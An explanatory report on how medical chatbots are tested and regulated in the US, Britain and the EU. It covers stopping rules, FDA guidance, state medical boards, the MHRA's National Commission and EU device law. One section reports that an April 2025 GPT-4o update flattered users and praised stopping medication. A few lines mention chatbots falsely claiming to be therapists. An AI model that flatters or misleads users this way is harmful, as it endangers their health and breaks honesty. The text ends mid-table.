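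If the failure recurs, the developer should protect users before it knows the cause. It could return to the previous version, or stop the chatbot from suggesting harmless causes of chest pain until the user has answered questions about warning signs. The developer can take longer to find the cause of the failure, which might be that a recent instruction to give shorter answers removed those questions. After repairing the fault, the developer has to prove that the repair worked and update the hazard log so that the next version gets the same test.

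The developer needs to quickly alert users who received the dangerous answer, because some may still be at home with symptoms. The message should be specific: "On Tuesday we told you that your chest pain was probably indigestion. That advice was wrong. If you still have the pain, call an ambulance now." A public notice is a poor substitute, but it is the only option for anonymous users.

Decisions to withdraw a product are hard to make fairly in the middle of an incident, when revenue and reputations are at stake. Developers should therefore write stopping rules before release, with a named person who has the authority to apply them. For the chest pain hazard, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

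| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case of serious harm that the chatbot's advice probably contributed to | Restrict advice on that symptom the same day and investigate |
| Three or more misses in a weekly test of 600 heart attack cases | Return to the previous version |
| Clinicians cannot review the flagged conversations within two days | Stop admitting new users |
| The same failure returns after a repair | Withdraw the function until outside clinicians have reviewed it |

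The thresholds need care because a rule that is too strict will stop a sound product. Suppose the chatbot's normal miss rate is one in 1,000 and the developer tests it on new cases each week. If a single miss triggered the second rule, there would be a false alarm in about 45% of weeks. With a threshold of three misses, false alarms would occur about once a year, and the test would still catch a rise in the miss rate to 1% in about 94% of weeks.

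Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no numerical rule of this kind. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but the decision depends on the judgement of officials who also want the experiment to produce data. Ending it suddenly could harm patients if they ran out of medicine. The safest response to a bad result is usually to move back a stage, so that physicians approve every renewal again and patients still get their drugs.

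### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it far too ready to agree with users. The BBC reported that one user had shared an answer in which ChatGPT praised the decision to stop taking medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described its response and acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

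The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user reports and OpenAI's own monitoring had made clear that the model was too flattering. That night, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI traced the failure to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had restrained its flattery.

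OpenAI withdrew the new version quickly, and restoring a known version was more reliable than rushing out another. The decision to release it was much worse. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. Its other tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like the answers tends to favour a model that agrees with them.

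OpenAI announced that it would add tests for this failure, and that problems with the model's behaviour would block a release even when other measurements looked good. That amounts to a stopping rule, though OpenAI announced it after the incident and published no threshold. OpenAI also explained the failure publicly in some detail, which helps other developers test for it. But a public explanation may never reach someone who stopped taking a drug that weekend because ChatGPT approved. To warn that person, OpenAI would have had to search the conversations from those four days for medication advice and write to the users who received it.

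## How regulators in the United States judge the evidence

A general-purpose chatbot can give health advice to millions of Americans without its developer showing a regulator any test results. The FDA reviews medical devices but has not treated these chatbots as devices. The states, which license doctors, have recently begun to claim authority over AI that does a doctor's work.

### Which chatbots the FDA reviews

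Two FDA guidance documents from January 2026 help define which software is regulated as a medical device. The first covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. Since 2016, US law has excluded such software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a healthcare professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, the FDA considers whether the software supports the professional's judgement or replaces it. The January version is more lenient than the previous one about software that gives a single recommendation. The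 FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

An assistant for doctors that cites its sources could qualify for this exclusion. But the law requires only that the doctor be able to check the basis for an answer, even if the doctor never does. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study suggests that citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

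The exclusion does not cover software for patients, so a consumer chatbot can avoid review only on other grounds. The second January document, on general wellness, provides such grounds for some uses. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and the FDA does not intend to review low-risk wellness products. The new version extends this policy to some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, if the maker offers them purely for wellness. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give personalised wellness advice. Dexcom said the feature did not need FDA review.

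General-purpose chatbots give wellness advice, such as suggesting a regular bedtime, but they also go beyond it, for example by telling a tired woman she probably has anaemia. They stay outside device review mainly because their developers do not present them as tools for diagnosis or treatment, and the need for review depends largely on intended use. That reason looks weaker each year, since a quarter of American adults now use chatbots to explain their symptoms and some developers sell dedicated health services.

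The FDA could settle which chatbot functions count as devices by publishing examples, but its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI did not include any. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency acknowledged generative AI's many uses in healthcare and added only that "some or all" might fall outside the focus of its oversight. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to stay vague about what their products are for. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

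### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them based on generative AI. However, the company UpDoc says it has FDA clearance for the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Both statements can be true because the FDA did not review UpDoc's product as a chatbot.

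UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for changing the dose. Patients then report their readings by voice or text, and the software tells them how much to take. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

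The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 as substantially equivalent to an older insulin product, d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and does not mention the language model. The evidence consisted of software documentation, including a risk analysis, and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks.

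Calculating the dose with a fixed algorithm is a good safety design because the model cannot invent a dose. But if a patient says her glucose is 118 and the software records 180, the algorithm will apply the right rule to the wrong number and may raise her insulin when it should not. The public summary contains no figures for how often such errors happen. It includes a change control plan that lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin as interface improvements. For software that takes readings by conversation, a new language is a bigger change than an interface improvement because it could introduce new misunderstandings.

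RecovryAI's patient-facing application has breakthrough status from the FDA but no authorisation. The FDA has given the same status to tools that draft reports on chest X-rays and to one that analyses pathology images with clinical data. To get this status, a company needs to show that its device could reasonably be expected to treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively. The company does not need to have proved this, so a developer should not advertise the status as evidence of safety.

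An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts some products from the requirement for premarket authorisation while companies collect data from real use by patients. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

### The advisory committee meetings

The FDA has asked outside experts about generative AI twice, at meetings of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The first, in November 2024, covered generative AI devices in general. The panel debated whether the FDA, manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for these devices, according to RAPS's *Generative AI*. One expert, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance mattered more than national governance because values differ from place to place. That might work for a hospital with its own AI team, but a person using a chatbot at home has no local governance.

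Interest groups also disagreed after the meeting. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market for the technology.

The second meeting, in November 2025, was about mental health. In its briefing for the committee, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA noted that it had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market, most of them sold as wellness products that the FDA had not reviewed. The agency acknowledged that users may not know the difference between these products and authorised devices.

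At the meeting, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used them for mental health. Most of the products that worried the experts were therefore ones the FDA does not review.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is the agency's fullest account so far of how it might judge generative AI devices. In the 30-page paper, the FDA asks the public 26 questions and proposes to rate each function on two axes, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail.

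The first axis is how independently the software acts. Software that gives information without directing the user, such as a heart disease risk score, ranks lowest. Software that directs an action, such as going to an emergency department, ranks higher, followed by software that acts under a clinician's supervision and then fully autonomous software. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rate low overall, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care would rate high even though it is only advice.

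Two products discussed earlier show how the axes work. One is an AI that can prescribe acne creams without a physician's prior approval, as Nolla's can after its first 100 patients in Utah. The other is a consumer chatbot that advises people with chest pain. The FDA has not rated either.

| | Acne prescriber | Chatbot asked about chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | High: the AI issues the prescription | Lower: the chatbot gives advice and the user decides |
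| Consequence of an error | Mostly limited: irritation or untreated acne | Severe: a user with a heart attack stays at home |

The FDA would expect risk to rise as a product moves up both axes, but these two products are in opposite corners, so the framework does not establish which is riskier. The chatbot probably needs stronger evidence because its user has little chance of spotting an error such as a missed heart attack, which can be fatal. The prescriber needs more evidence about its actions, such as whether it ever sends a pregnant patient an unsafe product.

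*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Independence stands in for probability, because an error is more likely to reach the patient when there is less oversight. The substitute is rough, since an autonomous system that rarely errs could be safer than a supervised one that errs often and has a tired reviewer. The axes also leave out the number of users, although a fault in a chatbot with 200 million users will hurt far more people than the same fault in a clinic's own tool.

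Several details of the framework would help patients. The agency is considering a higher rating for patient-facing functions, because patients are less able than professionals to judge an answer. It would assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information about heartburn can end with advice to stay at home. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive, though Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes this as still under consideration.

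### Competency assessment

Because nobody can test every question a user might ask a chatbot, the FDA proposes to borrow from how medicine assesses doctors, who take exams and work under supervision without first seeing every possible case. The developer would run benchmarks and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks, in four groups.

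| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies in time; staying within scope when users push against it; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; asking for missing information; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers to repeated and reworded questions; performance across groups of patients |
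| Agentic conduct | Planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

These elements cover most of the failure modes in a good hazard log, including some that ordinary benchmarks miss. For example, testers would check whether a chatbot reassures users too readily or refuses questions it should answer.

The FDA would want developers to set their test methods and passing scores in advance, and to test the finished product as users will get it. A company that builds a chatbot on GPT-6.2 Astra could not submit only OpenAI's scores for that model, because the company's own instructions, sources and filters may change the answers. The agency also wants the people grading the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. The same would apply to an AI grader. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its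 grader, so a company testing a device built on an OpenAI model would need to use a different grader.

For the second stage, clinical confirmation, the FDA lists five methods in order of rigour: past patients' cases, shadow deployment, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies of patients. It would not always require a prospective study. This flexibility is reasonable for a low-risk product, but it could be dangerous for a consumer chatbot. In the Oxford study, people using the models did far worse at naming a relevant condition than the models on their own. Past cases and shadow deployment would have missed much of that gap, and scripted actors might have missed it too. A patient-facing chatbot that influences whether people seek urgent care should have to pass a test with ordinary users.

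A developer also needs a standard for judging its chatbot when experts disagree about the right answer. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The second is easier to meet, and a chatbot could match the median doctor overall while missing more heart attacks than that doctor would.

Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA may let qualified third parties run benchmarks, maintain the test cases or judge the answers. Outside testers could keep their cases private and give every product the same test, so reviewers could compare scores. But if developers choose and pay their own testers, the testers have a reason to be lenient. The FDA would need to check their work, for instance by having a second tester repeat a sample of it.

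### Foundation models and agents

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the foundation model inside a product may determine safety-critical behaviour, such as what the product refuses to answer, while the device company has limited access to information about the model. To address this, the FDA has proposed a master file, in which the model's developer would give confidential information directly to the agency. Device companies could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug regulation, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

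According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups, and a commitment to announce updates. The FDA would not be authorising the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

Master files would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Confidentiality also limits their value. If a file showed that a model often confuses two drug names, the FDA would know, but the device company might not, and it could hardly add a safeguard without knowing about the problem. Companies should therefore negotiate for this information in their contracts rather than leave it to the regulator.

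The agency has proposed no separate rules for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use outside tools. It asks whether they need extra testing because people have fewer chances to intervene. Some agents will not be medical devices. An agent that books appointments, for example, could still delay treatment if it gave a patient with chest pain a slot several days away.

### What the paper leaves open

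None of these proposals is a requirement. The FDA states on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate the agency's expectations for evidence in future applications. The paper also does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything described in it.

The biggest omission is how much evidence each level of risk would need. Covington observes that the FDA proposes to scale evidence to risk but does not specify what it would expect in each part of the grid. The agency also does not explain how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. A developer can work out that advice about chest pain is high-risk, but not whether to test 300 emergency cases or 30,000, or whether to run a trial.

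Final answers may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. For example, the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The first clearances of generative AI could set precedents in the same way, so the evidence behind UpDoc's clearance deserves a close look.

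### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before release if its developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues strongly for this. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers the current version and its real users, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. At the advisory committee's 2024 meeting, the firm proposed that the FDA accept less evidence before release in return for automated tests every night after launch.

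One objection to relying on monitoring after release is that people may receive dangerous advice before it finds a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot misses 0.5% of emergencies and handles 2,000 a week. It has a 22% chance of passing 300 independent test cases without a miss ($0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$). If monitoring then takes four weeks to expose the problem, about 40 people will have received dangerous advice. With 3,000 test cases, the chatbot would almost certainly have failed before release.

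Monitoring must also be able to detect the harm. When someone has a heart attack at home after bad advice, the developer usually doesn't find out. Nightly tests would not help much either, because they repeat the kinds of cases the developer already thought of.

The exchange makes sense for harms too rare for any affordable trial to detect, if the developer can follow up patients. It makes little sense for failures that a few thousand written cases would reveal, because those cases cost little and put nobody at risk.

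The FDA may not adopt the idea. Lenz notes that earlier guidance let developers use data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the new monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

### What patients, clinicians and companies want

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and companies. The deadline for comments was 19 October. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Providers have an interest in this position,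 but they are right that a clinic cannot inspect a foundation model. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

People outside the industry told MedTech Dive that they supported more monitoring but also wanted the FDA to look at more products. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, asked for greater oversight of chatbots whether or not their developers market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considered commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. She thought vendors should keep their products working well after sale but said this was "not always happening".

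Companies were more divided. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules. Elad Walach of Aidoc called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Levy Friedman said many companies are avoiding regulated products until the FDA explains what it needs, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

### State medical boards

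The FDA regulates products, while the states regulate the practice of medicine. State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents these boards, set up a group to draft recommendations on AI (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

The federation's December recommendations cover AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. Under the proposed framework, software that chooses a cancer treatment or renews a prescription without direct review by a physician is practising medicine and must meet the same legal standards as a doctor, according to Yesil (2026) in *State Medical Boards Demand Authority Over AI*. The federation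 cannot make law, and its recommendations will take effect only where states adopt them, so Yesil's claim that the law is about to define autonomous medical AI in this way is premature.

Consumer advocates had asked for strict rules. A coalition argued in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) that independent evidence on the safety of using AI to renew prescriptions for long-term medicines was limited, and that injured patients may struggle to find out who is responsible. Public Citizen also wants boards to require records of what information the AI used, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. Without such records, a board could not investigate a bad prescription.

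### Laws on chatbots that pose as clinicians

Some states have passed narrower laws about how chatbots present themselves. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A 2025 Nevada law bars AI providers from claiming their systems can provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further the same year and banned AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as administration.

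Laws about how a chatbot presents itself are easy to enforce, since a transcript in which it calls itself a licensed therapist is nearly all the evidence a state needs. But these laws do not improve the advice. A chatbot that correctly identifies itself as software does not break the rules on false titles if it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

### Licensing compared with device review

Some experts would like to license medical AI as states license doctors, and the FDA's competency assessment borrows part of that idea.

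| | Device review | Medical licensing |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator judges | A product for a stated use | A person's fitness to practise |
| Main evidence | Tests of that product | Education, exams and supervised training |
| After approval | Incident reports and review of major changes | Complaints, investigations and continuing education |
| Who decides | The FDA, for the whole country | Each state |

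Licensing suits chatbots because they have more uses than a developer can list in advance. It also gives patients somewhere to complain about an individual case. But an examiner learns less from testing a language model than from testing a person. A doctor who can answer hard questions about heart disease will rarely get an easy one wrong, but language models sometimes do. A chatbot can also change overnight, unlike a doctor, when its developer replaces the model.

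Scale is another difference. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each make a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 consultations. A doctor with 4,000 consultations a year would make one such error every two and a half years. A chatbot with a million consultations a week would make 100 in that week. A standard that is acceptable for one doctor may therefore be too low for a chatbot.

The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). It would still let AI take on more clinical work, but only if evidence justifies giving it that authority (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). A state could combine the two models by requiring product-specific tests before an AI treats patients and naming a doctor or company that must answer to the board for its decisions.

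The boards' proposal could also reach products that the FDA leaves alone, because it depends on what the software does rather than on the developer's stated purpose, which largely determines whether device law applies. If a general-purpose chatbot tells a user which drug to take and no physician reviews the answer, a state that adopted the proposal would have to decide whether the chatbot had practised medicine.

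## How regulators in Britain and the European Union judge the evidence

Britain and the EU regulate some medical chatbots as devices. Like the FDA, both start with what the developer says the product is for. They differ mainly in who checks the evidence before release. In Britain, a developer can often release a symptom chatbot after checking its own evidence, whereas EU law normally requires an outside assessor to check it first.

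### When a chatbot is a device in Britain

Britain regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* explains that AI devices fall under the rules for software and intended purpose is a core principle of those rules. The MHRA applied this principle to language models in 2023. A model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims. It probably is one if the developer adapts it for medicine or claims it can do medical work.

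A symptom checker is therefore a medical device, while a general-purpose chatbot running on the same foundation model usually isn't. Consumer health services are harder to classify, because their developers have clearly adapted them to health questions but describe them as support for professional care.

The MHRA has been more specific about software that listens to consultations. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, its recent guidance confirms that some of these products are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A product that also suggested a diagnosis would probably be a medical device.

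### Why many products declare themselves Class I

Devices fall into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer assembles the evidence, declares that the product meets the law and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an approved body (a private assessor that the MHRA has authorised) must review the evidence first.

The classification rules come from a 1993 EU directive. They put software in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", and in Class I if no other rule applies. A developer that describes its chatbot as helping people to understand their symptoms can argue that it doesn't diagnose anything directly and so belongs in Class I, where nobody outside the company has to review its test results. If the developer advertised the same chatbot as a tool that diagnoses heart disease, an approved body would have to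 review those results.

Class I products still need evidence. According to the MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, manufacturers must document how their product meets the essential requirements for its intended use. The MHRA can demand this documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before patients use the product.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert group that advises the MHRA, criticised this arrangement in September 2026. HTN reports that the commission found that developers declare many AI products Class I, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, and that some products may need more oversight before release. In 2019, a British doctor publicised answers from Babylon Health's symptom checker, a self-declared Class I device. It suggested depression or a panic attack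 to a woman with sudden chest pain, but warned a man with the same symptoms about a possible heart attack. An outside assessor might also have missed this difference, but would have had a good chance of finding it by asking for results by sex.

Supporters of lighter rules reply that delay also harms patients. The Commission's chair, the eye doctor Alastair Denniston, argued in Digital Health's *Alastair Denniston* (2026) that fast adoption matters more than the illusion of perfect safety. Outside review is expensive and would add little for an app that reminds people to drink water. If strict rules make dedicated symptom checkers scarce, people will instead ask a general-purpose chatbot that no device regulator has reviewed.

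These are good reasons to keep self-declaration for low-risk software, but they are much weaker for a chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital, because its errors can kill people. An assessor could read the results of written tests without making the developer run a long trial.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the Commission in September 2025. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main conclusion was that regulators rely too heavily on a single check before release, even though AI products change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another.

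The recommendation closest to Utah's pilots is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. New AI models would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in practice. According to HTN, the Commission suggests starting with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, and adding risk controls while evidence accumulates.

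The MHRA would have to decide how much evidence is needed before the supervised stage can end. Suppose a hospital supervises 3,000 conversations with a symptom chatbot and 2% of the patients have an emergency, which gives only about 60 emergencies. Even if the chatbot recognises all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 5% by the $3/n$ rule. The supervised stage should therefore run until it has covered enough emergencies, however many conversations that takes.

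Staged authorisation also needs somebody to supervise the chatbot. A hospital can do that for a chatbot it offers its own patients, but nobody does it when a person uses an app at home. The MHRA could ask the developer to have clinicians review those conversations, although the clinicians would often read them after the user had acted on the advice.

The Commission also wants the MHRA to revise the definition of a medical device and the classification system, to deal with the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I. This may be the most important change for chatbots, because it could move symptom checkers into a class that needs outside review. The Commission would keep a proportionate approach for low-risk products, so the effect will depend on which products the MHRA counts as low-risk.

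After release, manufacturers would report more regularly on how their products perform, including any decline, and the MHRA would improve its Yellow Card scheme for incident reports. The public could search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. At present, patients can find very little information about whether a symptom checker has missed heart attacks.

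Healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would share responsibility with manufacturers. A manufacturer's contract with a hospital should state which risk controls each will run, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". That would help if, say, a safety case relied on nurses to review uncertain calls but the hospital had never agreed to pay for the nurses. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines.

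Sharing responsibility works only if the provider can do its part. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), by the University of Cambridge initiative ai@cam, warns that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial safeguard when the system has in practice already made the decision. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, told the MHRA that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

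Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's detailed account mentions a recommendation specifically about general-purpose chatbots. A wider definition of a medical device could bring some of them under the rules. Without that change, staged authorisation, performance reports and fines for breaking device law would not apply to the chatbots that most people use for health questions.

### What the British government has accepted

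The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out next steps for each of them, but accepting them did not change the law. The commitments so far are mostly to consult, draft and explore:

| Subject | Position after the response |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock, which will test methods; joining is voluntary |
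| Changes to AI devices | Draft guidance due by December 2026 |
| Definition and classification | Consultation to begin in 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will explore it |
| All 44 recommendations | Roadmap with dates and responsibilities due by spring 2027 |

*UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) and *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) both give this timetable. Headlines such as *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (Healthcare Today, 2026) are accurate but could easily lead readers to think that new safeguards are already in place. For now, developers must follow the 2002 regulations, including the stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents that took effect in June 2025, and a symptom checker that was Class I before the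 Commission reported remains in that class.

### How the EU classifies software

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced a 1993 directive and has applied since May 2021, is specific to software. It puts software in Class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

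Read literally, Rule 11 would put almost any symptom chatbot in Class III, because a user with a heart attack could die after bad advice. EU guidance softens this by also considering how much the software's output influences the decision:

| State of the patient | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step, as in triage | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
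| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A chatbot that sorts people with chest pain by whether they need an ambulance would probably be in Class IIb. Its developer might prefer to say that it only informs users, which would lower the class to IIa but not to Class I. A notified body will therefore examine the chatbot in either case.

Some symptom checkers that were Class I under the old directive can stay on the EU market until the end of 2028 without a new certificate, if their manufacturers met certain deadlines. They lose this protection if their design changes significantly. Replacing a decision tree with a language model would almost certainly count as such a change.

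### What a notified body examines

A notified body is a private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays it. Its auditors inspect the quality management system, which is the company's procedures for designing the product, controlling changes and handling complaints. Its specialists read the technical file, which includes the product's intended purpose, risk analysis, software tests, usability studies and clinical evaluation.

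If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years. It then audits the company at least once a year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The EU strengthened these checks after a scandal over the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body was certifying its quality system. The auditors had announced their visits, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. A chatbot company could similarly mislead an auditor by showing good results from a version it never released. The auditor should therefore choose some test cases and watch them run on the live product.

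Developers pay the notified bodies that assess their products, which creates a conflict of interest. National authorities limit the problem by monitoring notified bodies, and they can withdraw a body's approval. Assessments are also slow, often taking more than a year, and by then the supplier may have replaced the foundation model.

### How the EU judges clinical evidence

EU guidance divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. For a chatbot that asks about chest pain, the developer would first show that the signs it looks for, such as sweating and breathlessness, indicate a heart attack. Published research is enough for that. The developer then shows that the software processes its inputs correctly and reliably, which written test cases can establish. Finally, the developer has to show that the intended users get clinically useful results in the intended setting.

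The last part is the hardest for a patient-facing chatbot because, as in the Oxford study, people may do much worse with a model than the model does alone. The regulation also requires that devices for lay people perform properly given their users' skills and means. A notified body therefore has good grounds to reject a file that contains only benchmark scores. Another provision requires software to be repeatable and reliable, which is a reason to run each test case several times.

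The regulation sets no minimum number of patients. The manufacturer must specify and justify how much clinical evidence it needs, and the notified body then judges that justification. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation with patients. The manufacturer of a lower-class device can sometimes rely on data from an equivalent device, but this would be difficult for a chatbot, because another chatbot built on a different foundation model may fail in different ways.

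This flexibility lets the evidence match the risk, but two notified bodies could reasonably demand different amounts of it for similar chatbots. A published minimum for the most serious hazards, such as 600 varied heart attack cases, would make their decisions more consistent.

### Can a model that answers anything have an intended use?

Stephen Gilbert of Dresden University of Technology and colleagues argued in Nature Medicine in 2023 that chatbots built on language models need approval as medical devices when they give medical advice, but that the models of the time would struggle to get it. Risk analysis starts from a stated use, but a language model accepts any message and can produce a practically unlimited range of answers. The list of hazards is therefore never complete, and good results on tested questions don't guarantee safe answers to untested ones.

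A developer can restrict its chatbot to certain topics and approved sources, as AutoMedica did with SmartGuideline. But restrictions sometimes fail, and people will ask a symptom chatbot about their medicines even if its label excludes such questions. The developer has to test the chatbot on those questions too, because EU law covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Others reply that no regulator tests every possible use of anything, and that a sample of cases is enough, as in the FDA's proposed competency assessment. This is a fair answer as long as the sample is large and includes both easy and hard cases, and each serious hazard has its own pass mark.

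The argument is convincing against certifying a chatbot for "health questions" in general, but it doesn't show that a developer can't produce adequate evidence for a narrower product, such as one that advises adults on how urgently they need care. It also reveals a perverse incentive, because the developer of the narrow product has to pay for an assessment, while a company whose chatbot answers any question can avoid one by claiming no medical purpose.

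### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies alongside device law. It treats an AI device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, which includes most medical chatbots that qualify as devices. Their developers will have to examine training data for bias, keep automatic logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The notified body is supposed to check that developers meet these duties when it reviews the device file. The act took effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties.

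| Duty | Who must meet it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
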